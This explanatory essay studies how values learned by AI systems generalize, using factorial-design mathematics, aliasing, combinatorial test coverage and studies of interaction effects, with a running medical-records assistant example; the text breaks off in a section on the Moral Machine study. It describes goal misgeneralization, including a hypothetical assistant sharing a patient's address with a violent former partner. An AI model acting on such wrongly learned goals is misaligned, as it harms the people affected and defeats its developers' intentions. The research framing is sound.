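# How interaction order shapes the way learned values generalize

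## Values as functions of features: main effects, interactions and gaps in the data

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI system trained with correct feedback remains competent in situations unlike those of its training but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as one way a general-purpose AI model can become misaligned, meaning that it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Another is goal misspecification, in which a developer or user gives the model a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the one they have in mind. Developers can repair a misspecified goal by correcting the feedback, but with goal misgeneralization there may be no error in the feedback to correct, because several different goals would have earned the same feedback on every training example.

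*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early formal definition of goal misgeneralization. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The reward used in training is the intended objective, and the reward the agent appears to pursue in a new environment is its behavioural objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment, but its path through that environment looks more like the pursuit of some goal than the output of an unoptimized policy. For example, one agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to head for the right-hand end.

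Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea to any learning system. They also required that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, so that a mere loss of skill does not count. In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system based on its behaviour, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or has anything like a desire.

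Correct feedback cannot ensure that an agent learns the intended goal if another goal leads to the same behaviour in every training situation. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that the two goals make exactly the same policies optimal under all the conditions available in training. They prove that if a training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training, and the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another that diverges badly from it elsewhere, the method may return an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. The proof does not establish how often this happens. Real training methods tend to favour some of the goals that fit the training situations over others, and which goal a given method will produce is an empirical question. *Understanding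 Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a prediction problem, using agents from over 100 training pipelines and more than 250 unfamiliar test environments for each.

### Writing a goal as a sum of terms

Two goals are easier to compare when both are written as functions. A feature, usually called a factor in experimental design, is a property of a situation that can vary, such as whether a patient has consented. A value function maps the features of each situation or outcome to the score that a system's behaviour implicitly gives it. With n yes/no features, there are 2ⁿ possible situations, or cells, each with a score.

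Let each feature x equal +1 for yes and −1 for no. Then any value function has the form

f = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + … + w₁₂…ₙ x₁x₂…xₙ

with one coefficient w for each subset of the features. O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, proves that this expansion always exists and is unique. The construction is simple. For any one cell, multiply together n factors, each of them (1 + x)/2 if the feature is yes in that cell and (1 − x)/2 if it is no. The product equals 1 in that cell and 0 in every other. Multiply it by the cell's score, do the same for all the cells, add up the results, and the polynomial appears.

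The constant w₀ is the average score over all cells. Each term with a single feature corresponds to a main effect, which is the average change in the score when that feature changes from −1 to +1, taken over all settings of the others. Because this change is a step of two, the main effect is twice the coefficient. *The 2^k Factorial Design*, a set of course notes, identifies this factor of two as a source of confusion. Terms with two or more features are interactions, the part of the score that depends on features jointly, beyond the sum of their separate effects. The order of an effect is the number of features in it, so a main effect has order one and a two-way interaction has order two.

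Each coefficient is the average, over all cells, of the score multiplied by the product of the features in that term. If all cells are equally likely, these products are uncorrelated. The variance of the score is then the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant, so each order accounts for a definite share of the variance.

### The medical-record rule

For example, an assistant that handles requests for medical records might be intended to share a record if the person asking is a clinician (A) and either the patient consents (B) or there is an emergency (C). The score is 1 for sharing and 0 for withholding. The last column of the table gives the score after dropping every interaction from the polynomial.

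| Clinician (A) | Consent (B) | Emergency (C) | Intended score | Constant and main effects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | 3/4 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 3/4 |
| yes | no | no | 0 | 1/2 |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | 1/4 |
| no | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | no | 0 | −1/4 |

The assistant should share in three of the eight cells, and A is +1 in all three, so the coefficient of A is 3/8. For the product BC, the same three cells contribute +1, −1 and −1, which gives −1/8. Working through the rest yields

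f = 3/8 + (3/8)A + (1/8)B + (1/8)C + (1/8)AB + (1/8)AC − (1/8)BC − (1/8)ABC

The squared coefficients, apart from the constant, add up to 15/64. Main effects contribute 9/64 + 1/64 + 1/64 = 11/64, which is 11/15 of the variance. The two-way terms account for 3/15 and the three-way term for 1/15.

This rule is conjunctive rather than additive, since being a clinician, having consent or facing an emergency is never enough on its own for access. Main effects still carry nearly three quarters of the variance because a main effect is an average over the other features. Clinicians should get the record in three of their four cells and other people in none of theirs, a difference of 3/4. A rule can therefore be conjunctive even when main effects account for most of its variance.

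The additive scores in the last column of the table are wrong in five cells, yet sharing the record whenever the score exceeds a threshold such as 5/8 gives the right decision in all eight. Whether a value function contains interactions therefore depends partly on whether one looks at the decision or at a score underlying it. Geneticists meet the same difficulty when they ask whether mutations act independently. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, note that independence has to mean additivity in some quantity, and that researchers often need to justify their choice of quantity before they can measure interactions.

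### Order depends on the coding

Now write yes as 1 and no as 0, with small letters for the features in this coding. The same rule becomes

f = ab + ac − abc

The main effects disappear in 0/1 coding, even though the function is the same in every cell, because each term now expresses a different comparison. Sun and Tang (2022), in *Relationship Between Orthogonal and Baseline Parameterizations and Its Application to Design Constructions*, explain that an effect in ±1 coding averages over all settings of the other features, whereas an effect in 0/1 coding holds the other features at a baseline of zero. The baseline here is a stranger asking without consent and without an emergency. Changing any one of those three facts still leaves the answer at no, so there are no main effects. Poelwijk and colleagues call the averaged view global and the baseline view local, and they show that recoding the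 features turns one into the other, up to weighting factors.

The right coding depends on the purpose. Chen and Tang (2025), in *Minimum Aberration Factorial Designs Under a Mixed Parametrization*, recommend ±1 coding when the two settings of each feature have equal standing and baseline coding when one is the default. Many features that matter to values have a default (most requests are not emergencies), so statements such as "this exception involves four features" usually assume a baseline, even if the speaker does not mention one.

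Sun and Tang derive the exact link between the two codings. An interaction of size d among k features in 0/1 coding changes the ±1 coefficient of every subset of those features, including the constant, by d/2ᵏ. In the medical example, the coefficient of 3/8 for A is 1/4 from ab, plus 1/4 from ac, minus 1/8 from abc.

The consequences for exceptions are considerable. Suppose that a value function is right everywhere except in one cell of k features, where it is off by d. Choose the 0/1 coding so that 1 stands for each feature's setting in that cell. The error is then a single k-way term of size d. In ±1 coding the same error has size d/2ᵏ at every order from the constant up to the k-way term. (Some 0/1 codings are less convenient. If the exceptional cell is itself the baseline, the error appears as terms of size d at every order.)

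With ten features there are 1,024 cells, so an error of size d in one cell moves each ±1 coefficient by less than a thousandth of d. Main effects account for only 10/1,023 of the variance of this error. About two thirds of it lies in orders four to six, because most subsets of ten features contain four to six of them. If the intended answer is yes in half of the cells, a system that makes the wrong decision in just one cell still accounts for 99.6 per cent of the variance. That cell could be the one in which the assistant gives a patient's address to a violent former partner. Average variance can hide such a severe exception because it counts every cell equally, and a yes/no score makes every wrong decision equally large.

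Sun and Tang prove that if a function has no effects of order k or higher in one coding, it has none in the other, so an additive function is additive in both. Recoding can still change how the function's weight is spread over the orders below its highest.

### Order depends on the list of features

The order of a rule's interactions depends on which features describe it. If one feature, "there is a ground for access", replaces consent and emergency and is yes when either holds, the medical rule becomes a conjunction of two features, and its highest order falls from three to two. The effect is stronger for a rule that a doctor may see a record if doctor and patient belong to the same hospital. If x₁ is the doctor's hospital and x₂ is the patient's, each coded +1 for northern and −1 for southern, the value function is 1/2 + (1/2)x₁x₂, a two-way interaction with no main effects. If "same hospital"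 is itself a feature, the rule is a main effect.

So the order of an interaction always depends on which features are used to describe it. For a neural network, the relevant features are the ones it has learned, which may differ from the ones its developers would list.

Experimenters rely on three regularities about effects, which also depend on the choice of features and coding. How often they hold in practice has to be measured. Effect sparsity means that few effects matter, effect hierarchy means that lower-order effects tend to be larger, and effect heredity means that interactions are more likely among features that have main effects. *Effect Heredity* (2026), a help page from the statistical software maker JMP, distinguishes strong from weak heredity. Strong heredity requires a model that contains an interaction to contain every lower-order term made from the same features, while weak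 heredity requires only an unbroken chain of such terms. The medical rule has strong heredity in ±1 coding but lacks even weak heredity in 0/1 coding, where ab and ac appear without a, b or c.

### Aliasing

So far we have been able to inspect every cell, but training data rarely contain them all. Suppose that in the assistant's training data every clinician has the patient's consent and nobody else has it, while emergencies occur independently of both. A and B then always have the same value, so only four of the eight cells occur. The correct answer is to share in the two cells where A and B are both yes and to withhold in the two where both are no.

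Two effects are aliases of each other when the data always vary them together, so that nobody can tell them apart. *Fractional Factorials*, a textbook chapter on experiments that run only some of the possible combinations, gives the formal version: two effects are aliases on a set of cells if they agree throughout that set. In the assistant's data A equals B, so the product AB is always 1, and the eight terms of the polynomial collapse into four pairs:

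- the constant with AB, for a sum of 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2;
- A with B, for a sum of 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2;
- C with ABC, for a sum of 1/8 − 1/8 = 0;
- AC with BC, for a sum of 1/8 − 1/8 = 0.

From the data, we can recover only 1/2 + A/2, or equally 1/2 + B/2. Emergencies appear irrelevant, although under the intended rule they decide the answer for any clinician who lacks consent. The textbook chapter warns that an apparently zero effect may mean that both aliases are zero, or that they are equal in size and opposite in sign.

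More data of the same kind would not help. "Share if the person is a clinician", "share if there is consent", "share if both" and "share if either" all fit perfectly, and so does the intended rule. In all, sixteen yes/no rules fit, because the answer in each of the four unseen cells could be yes or no. Friedl and colleagues describe a case with the same structure, in which a model learns to predict whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which happen to be right. "The code is correct" and "the engineer would judge it correct" are then aliases, and they give different answers only for code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

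### Measuring the gaps

A conjunction is a particular joint setting of several features, such as "clinician, no consent, emergency". The t-way coverage of a data set, a measure from software testing, is the share of all possible conjunctions of t features that appear in the data at least once. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) adapted this measure to machine learning in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. To compare two data sets, they also use the share of t-way conjunctions in the test data that are absent from the training data.

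Three yes/no features have six single settings. The assistant's training data contain all six, so one-way coverage is 100 per cent. The three pairs of features have four joint settings each, or twelve in all. The data lack two of these, "clinician without consent" and "consent without clinician", so two-way coverage is 10/12, or 83 per cent. Three-way coverage is 4/8, or 50 per cent, because each missing pair setting rules out two of the eight combinations of all three features. If the assistant later meets all eight combinations, a sixth of the pair settings will be new to it.

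Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also use a stricter measure, the share of feature groups for which every combination of settings appears in the data. Two of the three pairs in the assistant's data meet this standard. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* applies the measure to 7,489 tests of spacecraft software with 82 variables. The engineers who wrote the tests had not aimed at coverage, but the tests completely covered 82 per cent of the pairs of variables.

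Coverage falls quickly as t, the number of features in a combination, rises. Twenty yes/no features have 760 pair settings, and a single example contains 190 of them. Any particular group of ten features has 1,024 joint settings, and a single example contains only one. No realistic data set can include every high-order combination, so these combinations are a natural place to look for values that training has left undetermined.

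In one simple test, gaps in coverage were associated with errors. Cody and colleagues trained an image classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones, describing each image by four coarse features. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the classifier was right on 49 per cent of images whose feature pairs had all occurred in training, and on 18 per cent of images with at least one new pair. Its accuracy on upright digits was 99 per cent, so accuracy fell by 50 points even on images that counted as covered, compared with 81 points on the rest. Such a fall is possible because coverage only reflects changes in the features chosen to describe the images.

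### Two kinds of order

The word "order" can describe a mistake or a gap in the data. The order of a wrongly learned effect is the number of features in the term that the system got wrong. The order of an unseen combination is the smallest number of features whose joint setting in the new situation never occurred in training. These two orders can differ, so a gap involving pairs does not necessarily produce errors about pairs.

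In the assistant's data, where A and B always coincide, the simplest new situation is a clinician without consent. Training included clinicians and people without consent, but never the two together, so this unseen combination has order two. If the developers wanted "share if clinician" and the assistant learned "share if consent", the learned function minus the intended one is B/2 − A/2, which contains only main effects. The assistant has attached its value to the wrong single feature, and an order-two combination exposes the mistake.

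The same gap can also hide a true interaction error. If the developers wanted "share if both" and the assistant learned "share if either", the two rules would have identical main effects and differ by 1/2 − AB/2, which is a constant plus a two-way term. Nobody could tell from the training data alone which kind of mistake to expect.

The mismatch can be wider, as when the training data consist of the four cells in which an odd number of the three features are yes. Every pair of features then appears in all four joint settings, so the data form a covering array for t = 2, with two-way coverage of 100 per cent. Any unseen situation is new only as a combination of all three features. Yet each main effect is an alias of the interaction between the other two features. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* illustrates this with the same four-run design. An experimenter who computes the effect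 of the third factor gets that effect plus the interaction of the first two.

For the medical rule, the coefficient of A (3/8) merges with that of BC (−1/8) to give 1/4. The coefficients of B and C (1/8 each) merge with those of AC and AB respectively (also 1/8 each), so each sum is also 1/4. An additive function with equal weights on the three features therefore fits the four cases perfectly, although the intended rule gives being a clinician three times the weight of either other feature. The additive function scores a clinician with consent at 1/2, the same as a non-clinician with consent in an emergency. The gap is of order three, and the errors include all three main effects.

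Learned values may go wrong outside training because of a conjunction of many features, which training data barely constrain, or because of a single feature that training never separated from another. A few examples in which two features that coincided in training occur separately can settle which one the system should value, but no feasible number of examples can cover every high-order combination. Which kind of error is more common in practice, and so which additional training data would constrain a system's values most, depends on how common high-order interactions are in the world and in human values, and on what learning systems assume about feature combinations they have never seen.

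## How often high-order interactions matter in experiments and software failures

Experimenters have always had to decide which interactions they can safely ignore, and their published results give one estimate of how common interactions are. The most useful results come from full factorial experiments, which test every combination of the features. No two effects are aliases in such an experiment, so the experimenter can estimate every term of the polynomial.

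Li's doctoral thesis, *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (2006), collected 46 full factorial experiments from journals and textbooks, in fields such as biology, chemistry, materials and manufacturing. Each feature had two settings. Many experiments measured several outcomes, or responses, so the collection contains 113 responses. Li, Nandan Sudarsanam and Daniel Frey published the same analysis in *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments* (2006).

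### Active effects in 113 responses

Because measurements are noisy, an estimated effect is almost never exactly zero. Li needed a rule for deciding which effects were active, meaning too large to put down to noise, and chose a method that the statistician Russell Lenth devised. It estimates the noise from the effects themselves, on the assumption that most of them are really zero:

1. Take the absolute size of every estimated effect and multiply the median by 1.5. If the effects were nothing but normally distributed noise, the result would be close to the standard deviation of that noise.
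2. Set aside any effect larger than 2.5 times this figure, since it is probably real. Multiply the median of the remaining effects by 1.5 to get the pseudo standard error.
3. Multiply the pseudo standard error by a cut-off from the t-distribution, which is higher when there are fewer effects. Any effect beyond this margin counts as active.

In principle, about 5 per cent of the effects that are really zero will exceed the margin by chance. One experiment in the collection tested how five features of a chemical treatment changed the brightness of laser-printed paper. It had 31 effects, a pseudo standard error of 1.56 and a margin of 3.45. Only the main effect of adding sodium sulphite exceeded the margin.

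Li's results for the whole collection were as follows.

| | Main effects | Two-way | Three-way | Four-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects estimated | 410 | 569 | 383 | 141 |
| Active effects | 170 | 63 | 26 | 4 |
| Share active | 41% | 11% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| 95% confidence interval | 37–46% | 9–14% | 4.5–9.8% | 0.8–7.1% |

The text of both the thesis and the paper gives 7.4 per cent for two-way and 2.2 per cent for three-way interactions. The table is more reliable, because its percentages match its counts (63 out of 569 is 11 per cent) and Li uses those percentages in the thesis's closing calculations.

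Effect sparsity holds for interactions but only weakly for main effects, about four in ten of which were active. Consistent with effect hierarchy, higher-order effects were less often active and typically smaller. Li rescaled each response to run from 0 to 100 and found that the median main effect was about four times as large as the median two-way interaction, which was more than twice as large as the median three-way interaction. There were many exceptions, including three-way interactions larger than the median main effect.

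The evidence for heredity is stronger. When two features both had active main effects, their interaction was active in 33 per cent of cases. This fell to 4.5 per cent when only one had an active main effect and to 0.48 per cent when neither did. Three-way interactions followed the same pattern, falling from 15 per cent when all three features had active main effects to 1.2 per cent when none did.

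Interactions can matter a great deal even in a system where all these regularities hold. One experiment in the collection measured drag in a wet clutch, which should transmit no torque when disengaged but in practice transmits some. The experimenter varied seven features, which gives 127 effects. Five of the seven main effects were active, along with nine of the 21 two-way interactions, seven of the 35 three-way interactions and none of the 64 interactions of higher order. The grooving of the friction material had almost no main effect but took part in five of the nine active two-way interactions, so an engineer who looked only at each feature's average effect would have concluded that grooving did not matter. Li also took logarithms of the response, which sometimes removes interactions, but here the number of active two-way interactions rose from nine to twelve.

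### From engineering experiments to unfamiliar situations

Some of the active high-order interactions may be noise. If every three-way interaction were zero, an error rate of 5 per cent would make about 19 of the 383 look active. Li found 26. For four-way interactions, chance alone would produce about seven, and Li found four. However, Li's data suggest the true error rate was well below 5 per cent. Where neither feature had an active main effect, only 0.48 per cent of two-way interactions looked active, about a tenth of what a 5 per cent error rate alone would produce. Many of the 26 three-way interactions are therefore probably real.

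The test may also have missed real effects. An experiment with three features has only seven effects, so an effect must be at least 3.8 times the pseudo standard error to count as active. Experiments with three or four features supplied 105 of the 113 responses. The whole collection included only 48 possible interactions of five or more features, so it provides almost no evidence about the orders that training data cover least.

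Li warns that earlier screening may have inflated all the shares. Researchers often run a cheap screening experiment first, drop the features that seem not to matter, and run a full factorial experiment on the rest. Nobody does this kind of screening on the situations an AI system encounters, so a randomly chosen interaction is less likely to matter there than Li's percentages suggest, although there are far more possible interactions. Screening may also exaggerate heredity, because screening experiments mostly look for main effects. They tend to eliminate features that act only in combination, so the full experiment never tests the interactions of those features.

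Hierarchy depends partly on how far experimenters vary each feature. Li, Sudarsanam and Frey point out that many experiments make small refinements to a system that already works, and over a small enough range any smooth function is nearly linear. Multiplying every feature's range by r multiplies main effects by about r, two-way interactions by about r² and three-way interactions by about r³, as long as the lowest-order terms of the function's Taylor series dominate. At four times the original range, the typical two-way interaction in their data would be as large as the typical main effect. Hierarchy measured near normal operating conditions is therefore weak evidence of hierarchy at extreme inputs.

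This argument applies to features that vary by degree, such as the size of a payment. A yes/no feature such as consent has only two values, so only its combinations with other features can be new.

Hierarchy also depends on the experimenter's choice of variables. The lift of an aircraft wing depends on its area, which for a simple wing is its length times its width. An engineer who varies length and width separately will find an interaction between them, while one who varies area will find a main effect. Aeronautical engineers therefore use area. The effects in published experiments are of low order partly because experimenters chose convenient variables, and a neural network may not have learned equally convenient features.

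A later study with a broader sample, *A Meta Analysis of Response Surface Designs* by Weese, Ockuly and colleagues, took a stratified random sample of 134 papers from more than 24,000 search results for 1990 to 2014 and analysed 263 responses. Response surface experiments use at least three settings of each feature, so they can detect curvature, such as an effect that levels off or reverses as the feature increases.

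| | Share active | Share active, corrected for multiple tests | Median size relative to standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 58% | 52% | 3.5 |
| Curvature in one feature | 45% | 38% | 2.0 |
| Two-way interactions | 21% | 16% | 0.9 |

The median main effect was 3.7 times the median two-way interaction, close to Li's ratio of four. Of the active interactions, 65 per cent involved two features with active main effects, 30 per cent involved one and 5 per cent involved none. These percentages are not directly comparable with Li's, which measure how often interactions were active given which main effects were active. But both studies found that active interactions seldom occur between features without active main effects. Only 48 of the 134 papers mentioned a screening experiment, so screening probably doesn't fully explain this. Weese and colleagues caution that their sample contains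 only published experiments, and researchers may not have published less successful ones.

Curvature, which involves a single feature, was more common and larger than two-way interactions. A system can therefore go wrong when one feature takes an extreme value, even without an unusual combination of features. For example, an assistant that learned from ordinary cases that more detail improves an answer might keep adding detail long after it stops helping.

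Response surface experiments do not usually estimate three-way interactions, but they can test whether a model with only main effects, curvature and two-way interactions leaves a systematic error. The test was possible for 255 responses and found such an error in 89 of them, or 35 per cent. The error could come from a higher-order interaction or from a more complicated curve in the effect of one feature.

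### Software failures and the interaction rule

Software engineers have studied the order of errors more directly. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions must hold together to trigger a failure, which is the order of the conjunction. If a microwave oven's controller fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the order is two.

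*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) compiles such counts for six applications. The table gives the cumulative percentage of failures that require at most the stated number of conditions.

| Application | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
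| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

The records behind these figures differ in quality. The medical figures come from 15 years of product recalls in the United States, but only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices had enough information to count the conditions. The NASA figures come from 329 error reports on a scientific data system during development. Kuhn notes in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* that researchers planted the errors in the collision avoidance software, whereas those in the other five applications occurred naturally.

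Most failures need one or two conditions, and progressively fewer need three or more. NIST researchers call this pattern the interaction rule. It also held for 3,045 software vulnerabilities that let an attacker make a service unavailable. A single condition was enough for 93 per cent of them, and none needed more than three. *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems* (Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, 2019) extended the comparison to ten data sets and still found no failure that needed more than six conditions. NIST says failures that need seven or more appear to be extremely rare.

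Failure reports are a biased sample, however. If each condition holds in half of all uses, independently of the others, a two-condition failure will occur in a quarter of uses and a ten-condition failure in about one in a thousand. Users and testers will tend to find, report and fix low-order failures first, so the remaining faults will have a higher average order. Failures above order six may therefore exist even though none are known.

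Exhaustive testing avoids this bias. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in several studies, tests covering all four-way to six-way conjunctions found every fault that exhaustive testing had found. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker describe one case in which NIST had written 36,626 tests of how browsers handle events such as mouse clicks, covering every combination of a limited set of input values. A set of 1,818 tests containing every four-way conjunction found all 72 failures, while a set of 1,342 tests containing every three-way conjunction found only 27. Many of the failures evidently needed four conditions, and none appears to have needed more.

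Such comparisons can mislead when the larger set finds more failures simply because it contains more tests. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker also looked for settings that would make a simulated computer network lock up. The 28 tests covering every pair of settings found none, the 161 covering every triple found two or three, and the 752 covering every four-way combination found 14. Random sets of the same sizes found on average fewer than one, three, and between ten and 13, so most of the increase came from the number of tests. That explanation is less convincing for the browser tests, where a third more tests found well over twice as many failures.

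### Why software triggers tend to be short

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that software failures require few conditions because decisions in programs depend on few variables. They examined 7,685 branching statements in aircraft software, where a test determines which code runs next. About 74 per cent of the statements involved one variable, and 94 per cent involved no more than two. Only 19 statements involved seven or more variables, including one that involved 19.

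Failures tend to have a higher order than individual branches, partly because programs nest branches. For example, a program may check whether pressure is below 10 and, only if it is, whether volume is above 300. A faulty line inside the second branch runs only when both conditions hold, so the failure involves two variables even though each branch tests one. If this is the reason for the interaction rule, the rule reflects how people write software. A neural network learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written branches, so its failures need not follow the same distribution.

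*An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing of Industrial Embedded Software Applications* (2020) examined conventional train-control programs into which researchers had deliberately inserted faults. Tests covering every pair of input values found 52 per cent of the faults on average, compared with 57 per cent for tests covering every triple and 60 per cent for tests covering every combination of four. These results suggest that faults may involve more conditions than earlier work had indicated.

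Another explanation is that the tests left out features that mattered. The behaviour of these programs depends on timing and on the exact values of continuous inputs, and the tests varied neither systematically. Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology*, warn that tests may not reveal faults involving features or settings that nobody chose to test. Testing more combinations of the chosen features does little to reveal such faults. For an AI system, a missing feature might be something about the user or the situation that its developers never thought to vary.

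People may disagree about how many conditions a known failure involves. Some of the browser and server reports that Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo studied did not make clear whether a condition was necessary or merely present. They counted such conditions, so some of the highest orders in the table may be too high. Counts can also be too low, because people tend to leave out conditions they take for granted. *T-Wise Presence Condition Coverage and Sampling for Configurable Systems* (2022) gives an example from software that users can assemble from optional features. The fault appears only if three conditions on the selected features hold and one other feature is absent. This makes it a four-way interaction, although it seems to involve two features.

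Conditions in a program's environment are especially easy to overlook. *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* (Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, 2016) compared simple bugs, which are often easy to reproduce, with bugs that depend on at least one indirect factor and are usually much harder to reproduce. The second group tended to need more conditions before they caused a failure.

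Low-order failures can still be catastrophic. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo point to the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket. Its horizontal velocity was higher than that of the earlier Ariane 4, which caused a numerical conversion in the software to fail. On the warship USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field caused a division by zero that crashed the ship's network. Each failure required only an unfamiliar setting of a single feature.

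### Average effects and failure triggers

The percentages from factorial experiments and from software failures both concern "interactions", but they measure different things. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker observe that interactions in a conventional experiment typically raise or lower a measured quantity, whereas in software they change the path a program takes, and the result is a pass or a fail. A main effect is an average over all the cells, while a failure trigger covers only the cells where something goes wrong.

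A failure that occurs exactly when k yes/no conditions hold behaves like the single-cell exceptions described earlier. In ±1 coding, its variance splits equally among all 2ᵏ − 1 main effects and interactions, so the k main effects account for k/(2ᵏ − 1) of it. That share is two thirds for two conditions, 27 per cent for four and just under 10 per cent for six. A failure that software testers call a two-way interaction would therefore appear in a factorial experiment mostly as two main effects.

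Lenth's method can miss a conjunction. If an experiment has four features and the response is the same in 15 of the 16 cells but very different in the last, all 15 effects have the same absolute size. The median equals that size, so the margin, which is larger than the median, exceeds every effect and the method finds none active. The method assumes that most effects are close to zero, but a single exceptional cell contributes equally to all of them. The low rates of active high-order interactions in Li's collection therefore do not rule out severe exceptions in particular cells.

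A value going wrong is more like a software failure than like an effect in a factorial experiment. A software failure is a departure from what the program should have done, just as a misgeneralized value is a departure from what the developers intended, and one disastrous combination of factors counts as a failure however little it changes the average. Factorial experiments describe the function that a learner would have to learn. They help show how far a learner could get by assuming that low-order effects dominate, which in engineering is often quite far.

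As with gaps in training data, one cannot tell from a trigger's order which effect the system learned wrongly. If the medical-records assistant relied on consent when it should have relied on clinician status, a software tester would record two failures, each with two conditions, even though the mistake is in the main effects. The high share of two-condition failures in the NIST data is consistent with many errors of this sort, but also with many genuine exceptions for particular pairs.

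The type of error can distinguish the two failures. If the assistant relies on the wrong feature, it wrongly withholds the record from a clinician without consent and wrongly shares it with a non-clinician who has consent. If it accepts either condition when it should require both, it wrongly shares the record in both cases.

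## How far human value judgements are additive

If human values were additive, the value of a combination of features would be the sum of the values of its parts, and an AI system that had learned the right weight for each feature would judge even unseen combinations correctly. Market researchers and psychologists have tested how well additive models predict people's judgements, and moral philosophers have debated whether such models could be right even in principle.

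### Choice experiments

In a choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in several features, and researchers infer how much they value each feature. In traditional conjoint analysis, an older method, people usually rate or rank the options. Researchers can fit models with or without interactions to either kind of data, although Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010) insist in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis* that the methods are distinct. Krieger, Green and Umesh (1998) describe a study by Elrod, Louviere and Davey that used both methods. Students evaluated flats that varied in rent, number of bedrooms, distance from the university and safety. An interaction would mean, for example, that distance mattered more where the walk home was dangerous.

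Main effects tend to account for the "vast majority" of the variance that a model can explain in choice data, according to *Lighthouse Studio*, Sawtooth Software's manual for its program that runs choice experiments. Most studies that estimate separate weights for each person fit well without interactions, although in some, interactions make the model much more accurate. This is a vendor's rule of thumb, and the features in such studies often resemble those of the flats. Nearly everyone prefers lower rent and more safety whatever the other features are, so an interaction can change the size of a preference but rarely its direction.

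A good fit to an additive model does not prove that people add cues, because a non-additive rule can also produce one. The medical-record rule is conjunctive, but main effects account for 11/15 of its variance, so the best additive scores correlate with the true ones at √(11/15), or 0.86. Early researchers on prediction from several cues concluded that people roughly add them, because additive models correlated highly with people's predictions. Birnbaum's (1976) data instead fitted an averaging model, in which the weight of each cue depends on how valid it is relative to the others. Under averaging, a mildly favourable cue can lower a very favourable judgement, which never happens under addition.

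### Why linear models predict so well

A linear model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results. Bishop and Trout give the example of a model that predicts the quality of a red Bordeaux vintage from its age and three climate features. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, summarises research in which these models predicted numerical outcomes, such as graduate students' grades, better than clinical intuition did. Dawes, who also worked on the question with Bernard Corrigan, said in a talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, that even models with randomly chosen weights did better than expert judges, as long as each weight had the right sign.

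These results concern predictions, not values, and a formula may beat an expert simply because it gives the same answer to the same case every time. Still, they show that ignoring interactions often reduces average accuracy only slightly. This is partly because Dawes coded every cue so that a higher value predicted a better outcome. With cues coded this way, even a conjunctive rule looks largely additive. Suppose the true score is 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise. The table gives the best additive fit, first when all four combinations of the features are equally common and then when the features are both present or both absent in 90 per cent of cases.

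| | True score | Fit, cells equally common | Fit, features usually agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both present | 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Only one present | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Neither present | 0 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Variance explained | | 67% | 91% |

As with the medical-record rule, either fit gives correct decisions with a suitable threshold. But the model that explains 91 per cent of the variance is worse at scoring cases with only one feature, because these are too rare to affect the fit much. Correlated features therefore make an additive model look best in the data that contain the least evidence about interactions.

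### Moral choices about a self-driving car

On the Moral Machine website, people in more than 200 countries made about 40 million decisions about which of two groups a self-driving car should kill when it could not spare both. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analysed the 15 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. The dilemmas varied in which of 20 kinds of character (such as a girl, a male doctor or a dog) were in each group, who was crossing legally and which group the car was heading for.

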